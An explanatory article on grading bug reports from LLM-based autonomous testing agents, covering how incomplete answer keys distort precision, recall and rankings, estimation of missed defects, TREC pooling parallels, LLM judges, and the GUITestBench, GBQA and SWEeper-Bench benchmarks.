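# Closed-set and open-set evaluation of bug reports from autonomous testing agents

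## What it means to grade an agent's bug report

Autonomous testing agents are programs, usually built on large language models, that operate a piece of software on their own and report the defects they find. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks. To decide which reports are correct, most benchmarks check them against an answer key, which is a fixed list of known defects. Reports that match an entry earn credit, but a report of a real defect missing from the list earns nothing or counts as an error. Some newer benchmarks therefore also credit correct findings that nobody listed beforehand.

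One report concerns version 8.6.0 of the ESPN sports app, from November 2025. An agent was looking for the screen that lists German second-division football matches. It opened a panel headed "Connect or Cast" and tapped a "Learn More" button, but nothing happened. The agent reported a defect, and Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree in *GUITester*, because the button is visible but does not open the support page it should. The agent described the problem more vaguely, noting that the screen did not match the expected result and that it suspected "a potential navigation issue".

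To check such a ticket, the people who run a benchmark would first have to decide whether those words describe a dead button at all. Then they would have to rule out other explanations, which arise easily. Two more tickets from the same agent read much like the one about the dead button, but both are mistaken. In the Zillow property app, the agent reported a dead link to an article because of a faulty observation. The page was only slow and had not finished loading within the three seconds that the system waited, on either of two attempts. The other ticket rests on a faulty expectation. In the ESPN app, the agent tapped "UFC", landed in a section on mixed martial arts (MMA) and reported a wrong destination, although the UFC is an MMA promotion and belongs there.

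### What the agent does and what it files

Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) describe a testing agent's work as a loop in *GBQA*, a benchmark made of small computer games. At step $t$ the agent observes the software's state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the software moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent then predicts what it should see after that action, compares the prediction with what it sees, and writes a report if the difference looks like an anomaly. The record of the whole run, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_N)$, is the trajectory. Their baseline agent also tries to reproduce an anomaly before reporting it. In *AI Agents for Web Testing*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) move the comparison to the end of the run. Their system, WebProber, clicks, types and scrolls through a website, and a vision-language model then searches the finished trajectory for defects.

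Reporting bugs is different from completing tasks, which is what most agents learn to do. When a button doesn't work, an agent trained to complete tasks looks for another way to proceed or assumes that its own tap missed. Gao and colleagues observed both behaviors in existing agents, and either one leaves a real defect unreported.

A good bug report includes at least the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug (Saha, Moran and colleagues, 2026, *Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports*). For the ESPN button, the observed behaviour would be that tapping "Learn More" has no effect, the expected behaviour would be that it opens the support page, and the steps would be the taps that lead to the panel. Human reporters often leave parts out. One user of a time-tracking app wrote that it crashed when restoring a backup, but left out the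 expected behaviour and most of the steps. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) surveyed developers and users of three large open-source projects. They found that developers value steps to reproduce, stack traces (a program's record of where it failed) and test cases, which are also the hardest things for users to provide.

The wording of a report also matters for grading, because a grader may have only the report to go on. Saha and colleagues had a language-model agent try to reproduce the same 40 Android bugs from different versions of their reports. The agent reproduced 68.3% of the bugs from reports that the researchers' tool had enriched with information from the running app, but only 43.3% to 53.3% from the original reports or from language-model rewrites that lacked this information. A benchmark that confirms findings by reproducing them therefore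 partly measures how well the reports are written.

### The test oracle problem

Of the three parts, the expected behaviour causes the most trouble. A test oracle is whatever a tester relies on to decide that observed behaviour is wrong. The term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the research since then. Some oracles come from a formal specification, and testers derive others from material such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the particular program. For example, a crash is nearly always a fault, although crashing may be the desired behaviour in a system whose purpose is to find crashes. Where none of these oracles exists, a person has to judge whether the behaviour is wrong.

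A button that does nothing causes no crash, so whether it is a bug depends on what the designers intended. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the paper that names closed-set evaluation as a problem in testing graphical user interfaces (GUIs), gives the example of a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen after submission. This is the intended shortcut in one app but a defect in another that should keep the user on the editable page, and a screenshot would not show which app the tester is looking at.

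Often nobody has written the expectation down. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to add a product to a shopping cart. The stated requirement is that the product is now in the cart. A competent tester also expects the earlier items to still be there, the quantity to be one and the subtotal to have risen by the right amount. An agent has to supply such expectations itself, and its judgement can be inconsistent. When Teoh and colleagues showed five language models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the cart contained only one item, they got seven distinct answers. An inconsistency that an agent flags may therefore be a fault in the software or in the agent.

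In the WebProber study, Ye and colleagues ran their system on the live personal websites of 120 academics and judged 85% of the bugs it reported to be false. Most of the false reports came from the tool that drives the browser. For example, its security settings could block a PDF that an ordinary visitor could open. A smaller share came from the agent's wrong assumptions, such as taking a mention of a 2029 conference for a typo, although conferences appoint organisers years ahead.

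Barr and colleagues model an oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activity to true or false, so it returns no verdict for some behaviour. They contrast it with an ideal "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but which they say nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. An answer key is a partial oracle whose verdicts people wrote down in advance. It marks some behaviours as wrong and contains no verdict on the rest. Problems arise when a benchmark treats a missing verdict as "not a defect".

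### Where answer keys come from

The most controlled source is the planted defect, which someone adds to the software on purpose so that its presence is known in advance. Teoh and colleagues automatically injected 110 bugs into four web applications. Evaluators know what each planted defect is and where it is, but planting reveals nothing about the faults the original programmers left in the same code.

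Issue trackers, the public lists where users and developers report problems, supply naturally occurring defects, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. Gao and colleagues took 26 such defects, across 12 Android apps, from GitHub.

Other keys come from repair history and list the bugs in an old snapshot of the code that people later fixed. *PROBE* (2026) uses a key of this kind, with 2,457 bugs from 20 code repositories, and also estimates what the key lacks. From the rate at which fixes arrived, it projects that people would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs in the snapshots within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. By this estimate, the key holds between about a quarter and a half of the bugs that maintainers would eventually fix, and it also omits the bugs they would never find.

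Human reviewers can build an answer key from scratch or check one from another source. For *GBQA*, a system of agents generated 30 games and injected bugs, a testing agent produced candidate reports, and three professional quality-assurance engineers checked the candidates independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. This process yielded 124 bugs. Because the engineers' task was to check candidates, a bug that the testing agent missed apparently could not get onto the list. Ye and colleagues searched 80 websites by hand and found 32 bugs, of which WebProber detected 19, or 59.4%. They warn that the true coverage may be lower because they may have overlooked some bugs.

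Each of these methods records only the bugs that a person or program had found or planted by a certain date, so none can establish that the rest of the software is free of defects. Entries can also be wrong. In an audit of *PROBE*, a language-model agent rejected 209 of the 2,457 listed bugs, or 8.5%. Human reviewers then labelled a sample of 100 without seeing the agent's verdicts. Both judged that some entries in the sample were wrong, but the reviewers rejected 12 and the agent 17, with only 6 in common.

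### Precision, recall and F1

Scores against a key need a matcher, a program or language model that decides whether a report describes a listed defect. Key recall is the share of listed defects that the agent reported. Key-only precision is the share of the agent's reports that match a listed defect:

$$\text{key recall} = \frac{\text{listed defects that at least one report matches}}{\text{all listed defects}}$$

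$$\text{key-only precision} = \frac{\text{reports that match a listed defect}}{\text{all reports}}$$

F1 combines a precision $P$ and a recall $R$ into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose that a key lists ten defects and an agent files eight reports, four of which match four different entries. Key recall is 40%, key-only precision is 50%, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 44%. F1 stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a recall of 90% and a precision of 10% give an F1 of only 18%. Augmented precision also counts reports of unlisted defects that a judge confirms as real. The judge can be a program, a language model or a person. If the judge confirms two of the agent's other four reports, augmented precision is 75%.

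Recall is calculated over defects and precision over reports, so three reports of one listed defect add one to the numerator of recall and three to that of precision, unless the benchmark first merges them, a step called deduplication. Published scores also differ in their units. Gao and colleagues calculate precision over tasks, dividing the number in which the agent detected the target defect by the number in which it reported any defect.

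Jiang and colleagues use recall as their primary metric because, they argue, a missed defect may reach users, while human reviewers can filter out false reports efficiently. How efficiently they can do so depends on the number of false reports. WebProber had 29 confirmed issues and a false rate of 85%, so someone would have to read roughly 190 tickets. Its recall would be the same if it had filed ten times as many tickets and found the same issues.

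### Which findings count, and what the grader has to go on

Closed-set and open-set evaluation differ in which findings can earn credit. Closed-set evaluation credits only findings on the answer key, while open-set evaluation can also credit correct findings that nobody listed beforehand. This distinction is easily confused with whether the grader has something to compare the report with. In reference-based grading, the grader has, for example, a defect list, a reference fix or a specification. In reference-free grading, the grader judges the report using only evidence from the run.

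The most familiar reference is the answer key, and a matcher that has only the key can do only closed-set evaluation. A grader with access to other evidence can also assess reports of bugs that are not in the key. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and gives it the list of planted defects, the game's source code and the full trajectory. The judge first checks each report against the list. If nothing matches, it investigates whether the report describes an unintended bug in the game. Confirmed bugs of this kind count as "extra" and are reported separately. The judge marks a report as false if the evidence contradicts it, and as inconclusive if the evidence cannot settle it. A reference also need not list any defects. Chen and colleagues, for example, give their judge criteria for correct behaviour in each app.

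The table shows how the answers to the two questions combine, using an invented recipe app as the software under test. The app has ten planted defects and an unintended fault in its unit converter.

| | Reference-based grading | Reference-free grading |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed-set evaluation** | A matcher compares each report with descriptions of the ten planted defects. A report that the kitchen timer resets when the screen locks matches one and earns credit. A report about the converter matches none. | The organisers wire a hidden alarm to each planted defect. The grading program has no descriptions and gives credit when an alarm goes off during the run. The converter has no alarm. |
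| **Open-set evaluation** | A judge reads the app's specification, which requires conversions to be correct to the nearest gram. A report that the converter is 30 grams out earns credit. | A judge sees only the recording of the run, in which the converter turns two cups of flour into minus 240 grams. The report earns credit. |

Closed-set evaluation can be combined with reference-free grading because the list of known bugs can be built into the software as a set of alarms instead of being given to the grader. In the open-set, reference-free case, the judge faces the full test oracle problem. A negative weight of flour is always wrong, but an error of 30 grams would be hard to spot in a recording, and a judge with no specification might miss it or mistake a deliberate rounding rule for a bug.

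### Where the term "open set" comes from

The terms "closed set" and "open set" come from computer vision. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed that almost all image recognition experiments were "closed set", meaning that every class of object in the test had also appeared in training. In real use, a program trained on dogs, frogs and birds will eventually be given a picture of a raccoon. Open-set recognition requires it to label the raccoon as unknown instead of choosing the nearest known class. Researchers evaluating face recognition had already used the idea for people missing from the gallery of known identities. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) define the setting similarly, as one where knowledge is incomplete during training and unknown classes appear in the test.

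Grading bug reports differs from open-set image recognition in that the grader, rather than the system being tested, lacks knowledge. Image-recognition experimenters simulate the unknown by withholding some classes from training, so they still know what each picture shows and can mark every answer. Scheirer and colleagues even calculate how open a problem is from the numbers of classes in training and testing. The organisers of a bug benchmark can't do the same because nobody knows how many defects the software contains. They also can't simply reject an unlisted finding, as an open-set classifier should reject a class it has never seen, but have to investigate it and give credit if the defect is real.

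## How an incomplete answer key distorts precision, recall and rankings

Suppose an app has 20 real defects and a benchmark's answer key lists eight of them. Agent A files ten reports. Six describe listed defects, three describe real defects missing from the key, and one is false. Agent B files seven reports, of which six describe listed defects and one is false. Neither agent reports the same defect twice, and the matcher makes no mistakes. The table compares the scores the benchmark would publish with the scores based on all 20 defects.

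| | Agent A, against the key | Agent B, against the key | Agent A, against all 20 defects | Agent B, against all 20 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6/10 = 60.0% | 6/7 = 85.7% | 9/10 = 90.0% | 6/7 = 85.7% |
| Recall | 6/8 = 75.0% | 6/8 = 75.0% | 9/20 = 45.0% | 6/20 = 30.0% |
| F1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 44.4% |

B leads A by 13 points of F1 when scored against the incomplete key, although A found three more real defects and filed no more false reports than B. Against all 20 defects, A leads by nearly 16 points. A also goes from trailing B to leading on precision, and from a tie to a clear lead on recall.

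The key makes A's precision look too low and both agents' recall look too high. Recall looks too high because the listed defects were easier for these agents to find. A, for example, found six of the eight listed defects but only three of the twelve unlisted ones. If the key were a random sample of all the defects, recall measured against it would be right on average.

### The size of the error

Let an agent file $n$ reports, of which $m$ match the key, $u$ describe real but unlisted defects and $f$ are false, so that $n = m + u + f$. Then

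$$P_{\text{key}} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_{\text{true}} = \frac{m+u}{n}, \qquad P_{\text{true}} - P_{\text{key}} = \frac{u}{n}$$

Key-only precision is therefore lower than true precision by the share of reports that are real but unlisted. The gap is 3/10, or 30 percentage points, for A and zero for B. Augmented precision equals true precision if the judge makes no errors.

If both agents had the same share of real but unlisted reports, both would lose the same number of points and the ranking would not change. The ranking reverses when the shares differ by more than the better agent's true lead. A's true lead in precision is 4.3 points, far less than the 30 points it loses.

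The same relation can be written as a product:

$$P_{\text{key}} = P_{\text{true}} \times \frac{m}{m+u}$$

The second factor is the share of the agent's real findings that are on the key, which is 6/9 for A and 1 for B. If the key were a random 40% of the app's defects, this factor would be about 40% for every agent. The ranking by precision would stay the same, but more precise agents would lose more percentage points. A true precision of 90% would be measured as 36%, and one of 50% as 20%.

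Because real keys are not random samples of defects, an agent that finds the kinds of defect common on the key keeps most of its credit, while an agent that also finds other kinds loses more. A third agent, C, that reports all 20 defects and nothing else has a key recall of 100%, but its key-only precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its F1 is 57.1%. C therefore ranks last of the three, even though it found every defect and made no false reports. Once C has reported all eight listed defects, every further correct report lowers its score. A developer who tunes an agent on such scores has a reason to make it withhold reports of unfamiliar defects. Results from the BugGym benchmark, discussed later, illustrate that rankings can also reverse in real data.

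*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) grades this way. It tests whether a second language model finds defects missed by the model that wrote the material. A model produced 30 pieces (ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and five defects were planted in each, giving a key of 150 entries. A program compared the reviewers' findings with the key by line number, keywords and error type, and counted every unmatched finding as a false positive. Song notes that this includes correct findings of defects that existed before the planting. Some such defects are likely, since a language model wrote the material.

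Precision ranged from 21.0% to 35.1% across the study's ten conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight reviewer, had the highest precision but also the lowest recall, 20.0%, in the same condition. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, 38.4% and 39.8% in its two conditions, but its precision was only 28.6% and 27.5%. This pattern could arise because the answer key penalises better reviewers or because a stronger model files more false reports. The data can't separate the two explanations because nobody checked the unmatched findings by hand. Reviewers from a different developer than the writer produced 1,995 of these findings and labelled 54.7% of them major or critical. The matcher can also err in the agent's favour, because it credits a finding that points to the right line even if the finding describes a different problem.

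### Checking a sample of the unmatched reports

A benchmark doesn't need to check every unmatched report to estimate true precision. Suppose people draw $s$ of the $n-m$ unmatched reports at random and find that $r$ of them are real. The share of real reports in the sample is $\hat q = r/s$, and the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{true}} = \frac{m}{n} + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\hat q$$

with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

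$$\hat P_{\text{true}} \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{n-m}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{s}}$$

On 40 apps like the one above, and at the same rates, agent A would file 400 reports, of which 240 would match and 160 would not. If people check 40 of the 160 and find 30 real, then $\hat q$ is 75%. The estimate of A's true precision is 60% plus 40% of 75%, which makes 90%, and the interval runs from 84.6% to 95.4%. The interval is fairly narrow because the matched reports need no checking, so the uncertainty in $\hat q$ counts only for the 40% of reports that did not match. (It is also slightly too wide, because 40 reports are a quarter of the whole pile. The usual correction for sampling from a finite set reduces the margin from 5.4 points to 4.7.)

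At these rates, Agent B would file 280 reports, and all 40 of its unmatched reports would prove false when checked. Its precision of 85.7% lies inside A's interval, so 40 checks of A's reports are too few to show that A is more precise. With 100 checks and the same proportion of real reports, A's interval would run from 86.6% to 93.4%, and B would fall below it. In Song's study, checking 100 of the 1,995 would have estimated the share of real defects to within ten percentage points.

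The sample has to be random. If the organisers check only the reports that look most convincing, $\hat q$ will be too high. They should also merge duplicates first, since ten reports of one defect are all right or all wrong, so they carry much less information than ten separate findings. Any errors the judge makes directly affect the estimate.

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) combines a full check with a sample. The system searches compiled programs for out-of-bounds memory accesses without using the source code. The answer key holds 20 known vulnerabilities from ten projects and took experts more than 40 person-days to build. Veritas found 18 of the 20. Its early stages produce candidate findings, and its last stage runs the program to confirm or reject each one.

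For seven program versions, which contain nine of the known vulnerabilities, Zheng and colleagues put all 623 candidates through this last stage and report no false positives. Validating all 3,344 candidates from the other versions would have cost about $6,000 and taken over ten days if run one after another, at an average of $1.79 and more than four and a half minutes each. They validated 334 and report two false positives, or 0.6%. If the 334 were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits such small counts, would run from about 0.2% to 2.2%, or between about 5 and 72 false positives among the 3,344. The true uncertainty is larger, because Zheng and colleagues did not merge duplicate candidates.

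This is a much better basis for a claim about precision than counting every unmatched finding as false. But the comparison with other tools is uneven. The study generally counts a finding that matches no known vulnerability as a false positive, whereas it bases Veritas's count on the validation stage, which is part of the system under test. On the same seven program versions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was assigned 186 false positives and Meta's static analyser Infer 299. Some of these could be real vulnerabilities missing from the answer key, so Veritas's zero is not quite comparable with these counts.

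### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Sampling can correct precision because someone can check the doubtful reports, but recall also depends on defects that appear in no report. In the example, checking A's unmatched reports adds three defects to the eight on the key, making 11 known defects. A's recall is then 9/11, or 82%, and B's is 6/11, or 55%. Both are upper limits. The true values are 45% and 30%, because another nine defects appear neither on the key nor in any report. Software engineers have two older methods for estimating how many such defects there are.

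One is error seeding. Gerald Weinberg described planting errors in programs in 1970, as a way to train programmers and keep them alert. He borrowed the idea from an air-defence system that did something similar to the operators watching its radar screens. Harlan Mills of IBM turned to the statistical side in a 1972 report on validating programs. If a tester finds $d$ of $D$ planted defects and also finds $x$ real ones, and if real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, then the tester has found the same fraction of both. The estimated number of real defects is

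$$\hat N = \frac{xD}{d}$$

Suppose the organisers plant ten new defects in the example app, and agent A finds five of them along with its nine natural ones. The estimated number of natural defects is $9 \times 10 / 5 = 18$, close to the true 20. But if the planted defects are more obvious than the natural ones and A finds nine of the ten, the estimate drops to 10, and the organisers would put A's recall at 90%, twice its true value. Anyone who uses recall on a benchmark with only planted defects to judge how many natural defects an agent would find is also assuming that both kinds are equally easy to find.

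The other method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals and needs no planting. Two agents test the same software independently. The first finds $n_1$ real defects, the second finds $n_2$, and $b$ defects are in both sets. If the second agent finds the same fraction of the first agent's defects as of all defects, then $b/n_1 = n_2/N$, and so

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{b}$$

If one agent finds ten defects, another finds eight and four are in both sets, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The formula requires counts of the defects each inspector found alone and those both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out. With bug reports, getting these counts requires reliable deduplication across agents.

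The estimate can be far too low, as it is for agents A and B. Each found six of the eight listed defects, so they share at least four. If they share five, the estimate is $9 \times 6 / 5 = 10.8$. Together they found ten distinct defects, so by this estimate about one remains to be found, although the actual number is ten.

Unequal difficulty alone is enough to cause such an error. Suppose that ten of the 20 defects are easy and each agent finds each of them with a probability of 80%, while ten are hard and the probability is 10%. On average, each agent finds nine defects. Both find the same easy defect with a probability of 64% and the same hard one with a probability of 1%, so they have 6.5 defects in common on average. The estimate comes to about $81/6.5 = 12.5$, even though neither agent influenced the other. In general, if $p$ and $q$ are the two agents' chances of finding a given defect,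 with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ over all the defects, then approximately

$$\hat N \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \operatorname{cov}(p,q)}$$

When the defects that are easy for one agent to find are also easy for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. This is likely when the agents are built on the same language model or on models with similar training.

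Song's data allow a direct test of capture-recapture, because the number of planted defects is known to be 150. In one pairing, a fresh session of the model that wrote the material found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives $56 \times 64 / 35 \approx 102$, about a third too low. The study's two reviews by the writing model alone found 64 defects together, and the same formula gives fewer than 80. This fits the overlaps Song measured, which were 52% to 62% of findings between sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% between sessions of different models. Using different models therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

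More elaborate versions of the method drop some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to reports from large groups of hired testers. It sorts the versions into four types, according to whether they allow for bugs of unequal difficulty and testers of unequal ability. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 distinct bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch. Having so many bugs appear only once suggests that many others have not been found, and the estimated total is 24. Such estimates need more than two testers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results. Even with four agents, the estimate would be too low if they all missed the same defects.

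### The same problem in document search

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked with incomplete keys for decades. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of workshops that began in 1992, gives participants documents and topics, and their systems return a ranked list of documents for each topic. Nobody can read every document for every topic, so TREC uses pooling. The organisers merge the top documents from many systems' lists into a pool, and people judge each one. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. For the 1999 collection, TREC-8, assessors judged 86,830 topic-document pairs, roughly one in 300 of the possible pairs for 50 topics and about 525,000 documents.

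Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested whether this was fair. He found that pooling missed many relevant documents, so the published recall figures were probably too high, but comparisons between systems appeared reliable. He rescored each system after removing from the key the relevant documents that it alone had contributed, as if it had never been in the pool. Scores changed by an average of only 0.5% for one collection and 2.2% for another. According to TREC's summary of the study, the missing relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems. In terms of the algebra above, all the systems had a similar share of real but unlisted findings, so the rankings remained reliable.

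Rankings do not always hold when the answer key is incomplete. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, describe a run in a 2005 collection that built its queries from documents judged relevant in an earlier collection. Of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool, about 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Its overall score was close to the median, but would have been 23% lower without its own contributions to the key. The 2005 collection had about twice as many documents as the earlier one and shallower pools, which had filled with documents containing the words of the topic's title. A system that found relevant documents by other means would have been at a disadvantage if it had been evaluated after the judging ended. New testing agents are usually in this position because they are evaluated after the organisers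 have finished the key.

A large and varied pool can prevent this. For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin ran three neural search models and two keyword baselines on TREC-8, more than 20 years after it was built. These runs, together with old runs that had never been in the pool, yielded 3,842 unjudged documents. Assessors judged them and found 158 relevant, about 4%. Adding these to the key left the ranking of 134 runs almost unchanged, with a Kendall's $\tau$ above 0.99 ($\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other). But the original pool had taken the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, and the 1999 submissions included effective runs in which people had steered the search. Few bug benchmarks have a comparable pool. One testing agent produced the candidates for the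 GBQA key, so that key is more like a pool with a single contributor.

Search researchers have also changed the scoring. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, randomly removed judgements from three TREC collections and watched how the rankings changed. Standard measures, which treat an unjudged document as irrelevant, broke down as the judgements thinned out. They proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. For a topic with $R$ relevant documents,

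$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{|n \text{ ranked higher than } r|}{R}\right)$$

where $r$ runs over the relevant documents and $n$ over the first $R$ documents in the list that people judged irrelevant. On TREC-8, rankings by a close variant of bpref stayed essentially the same until only about a quarter of the judgements remained. Buckley and Voorhees warn that bpref may still treat novel systems unfairly, since their irrelevant results are less likely to be in the pool.

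A bug benchmark cannot copy this measure directly, because a typical answer key lists defects but no confirmed non-defects. Ignoring the unmatched reports would therefore give every agent a precision of 100%. To use the measure, the organisers would also have to keep the reports that people have checked and rejected. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes a more modest option for search, which is to publish the range of scores that the unjudged items allow. In the example, A's precision would lie between 60% and 100% and B's between 86% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so readers could see that the key is not enough to tell which agent is more precise. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a search evaluation on coronavirus research, recommends caution when one system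 has many more unjudged results than another, for example by requiring a larger difference in scores before calling one better. That caution applies here, because four in ten of A's reports are unmatched, compared with one in seven of B's.

### Language models as judges of the missing entries

More recently, researchers have used language models to judge documents that people have not judged. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) argues that a model is cheap enough to judge every document that any system retrieves, so no system loses credit for finding something new. Documents that no system retrieves remain unjudged, so recall stays uncertain.

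Researchers disagree about whether automatic relevance judgements can replace human ones. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two on 2024 TREC data and found a $\tau$ of 0.89 between the system rankings they produced. They concluded that automatic judgements can replace fully manual ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that weak systems, which any method can tell apart, inflate this figure. Among the top 20 systems, $\tau$ fell to 0.51, which means that the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. One run, designed to exploit automatic judging by ranking documents with a language model, came fifth by the automatic judgements and 28th by the human ones. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences, because people had judged only 27 queries.

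Their larger objection is circularity. Ian Soboroff, in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it, so a model that grades search systems is in effect a competing search system. Clarke and Dietz simulated every participant using the grading model to reorder its results. Human judges rated the reordered results higher, so participants would have good reason to reorder them, but the grading model could then no longer rank the systems correctly. Among the top five, $\tau$ between the automatic and human rankings was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by the automatic judgements but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human ones.

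Later work suggests that the answer depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that language models too readily judged documents relevant. Their judgements were still usable for comparing systems by measures that depend on where relevant documents rank, but inadequate for precision and recall over the first ten results. This is discouraging for bug benchmarks, which mostly score unranked reports by precision and recall. A judge that accepts reports too readily would count false reports as discoveries, which would most benefit agents that file many of them.

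The circularity problem arises again when a language model confirms the unlisted findings of an agent built on the same model. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli et al., 2023), an early statement of this worry, offers one possible answer, which is that the judge could have more information than the system it grades. This is often feasible with bug reports, because the organisers can give the judge the source code, a specification or the result of a replay, none of which the agent had when it filed the report.

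## GUITestBench, GBQA and SWEeper-Bench: only listed bugs count

Three benchmarks from 2026 handle unlisted findings in the simplest way, by giving them no credit. GUITestBench tests agents on Android apps, GBQA on small computer games, and SWEeper-Bench on web applications. They differ in how their makers built the answer key, what an agent must submit, and whether a correct report of an unlisted bug lowers the agent's score.

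### GUITestBench: one target defect per task

Gao and colleagues built GUITestBench alongside GUITester, the agent that found the dead "Learn More" button in the ESPN app. They wrote five to six navigation tasks for each of the 26 defects they took from GitHub, 143 in total, and each task has exactly one target defect.

Each task steers the agent towards a known defect, more or less openly, instead of simply asking it to test an app. Gao and colleagues do this because in practice nobody knows beforehand where the defects are, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent's reports are correct. In one app that stores cards with barcodes, the "Navigate Up" button returns the user to the home page instead of the search results. A "defect-oriented" task tells the agent to search for "Phone", open a particular card, note its ID and return to the search list, which means pressing the faulty button.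 An "exploration-oriented" task asks only which of the "Phone" cards has a certain type of barcode. To answer, the agent has to open several cards, so it should run into the defect.

A language model wrote candidates for the exploration-oriented tasks. A GUI agent tried them, and the researchers kept only those in which it reached the defect. This guarantees that the tasks are feasible, but it also excludes defects that such an agent can't reach. The instructions narrow the search further, because Gao and colleagues gave the existing agents they tested a checklist based on the kinds of defect in the benchmark. It lists five kinds of fault, such as a wrong destination or an action with no effect.

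Grading depends on how many actions it takes to trigger the defect. In 62% of the tasks one action is enough, and a program checks whether the agent reached the right screen and performed exactly that action there. The other tasks need a sequence of actions, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, compares the trajectory with a description and screenshots of the defect. It checks that the agent set up the preconditions, performed the triggering action and ended in the faulty state. The agent may type different text from the example in the description, but it can't skip the triggering action.

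Both checks examine what the agent did more than what it wrote. The existing agents report a defect by outputting only the text "GUI_BUG", with no description, so an agent that triggers the target but raises the flag because of something else could receive credit by accident. Chen and colleagues also object that predefined checks of this kind do not generalise beyond closed-set evaluation.

GUITestBench calculates precision over tasks, which can penalise a correct report. Suppose an agent reports something in 60 of the 143 tasks and detects the target in 40 of them. Its precision is 67%, its recall 28% and its F1 39.4%. If it also reports a real but different defect in 20 more tasks, where it missed the target, its precision falls to 50% and its F1 to 35.9%. Reporting those 20 defects in tasks where it also detected the target would not have changed its score, because the formula counts tasks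 and not reports.

GUITester has four agents. A planner divides the task into steps and adds small tests, such as typing special characters into a search field. An executor operates the app. After each action, a monitor checks whether the screen looks as expected, but does not try to explain any difference. A reflector then examines the trajectory, with taps marked on the screenshots, and decides whether the app or the agent was at fault. In the ESPN run, tapping outside the "Connect or Cast" panel had closed it unexpectedly. The reflector correctly attributed this to the agent and the dead button to the app.

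The best existing agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It reached an F1 of 23.0% with one attempt per task and 33.4% with three attempts, where one success is enough. GUITester, using the same model as its executor, reached 32.2% and 48.9%. Gao and colleagues publish recall and F1 but not precision, which follows from the other two:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

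With three attempts, GUITester's recall of 47.9% and F1 of 48.9% imply a precision of about 50%, so it reported a defect in roughly 137 of the 143 tasks and received credit in about half of them. By the same calculation, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on its own reported defects in about 88 tasks and received credit in 39. GUITester thus made uncredited reports in around 69 tasks, compared with about 50 for the simpler agent. Some of these reports could describe real defects, since the apps are ordinary open-source software with their own faults, but the scoring counts them all as errors.

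Gao and colleagues also ran GUITester on released versions of commercial apps, for which they had no answer key. Besides the ESPN button, they present four findings as genuine:

- In Harbor Freight, a tool retailer's app, tapping a 5,500-lumen lamp opened the page of a 1,000-lumen one.
- In Fox News, a search for "@#$%" returned unrelated stories instead of no results.
- In Booking.com, the keyboard stayed on the screen after the user had edited an email address and gone back.
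- In Pinterest, closing the dialog for reporting a picture also closed the menu from which the user had opened it.

The wrong lamp is plainly a bug, but whether Pinterest's menu should stay open is a design question, and the researchers used their own judgement as the test oracle. None of the five findings would count on GUITestBench, because none is among its 26 defects.

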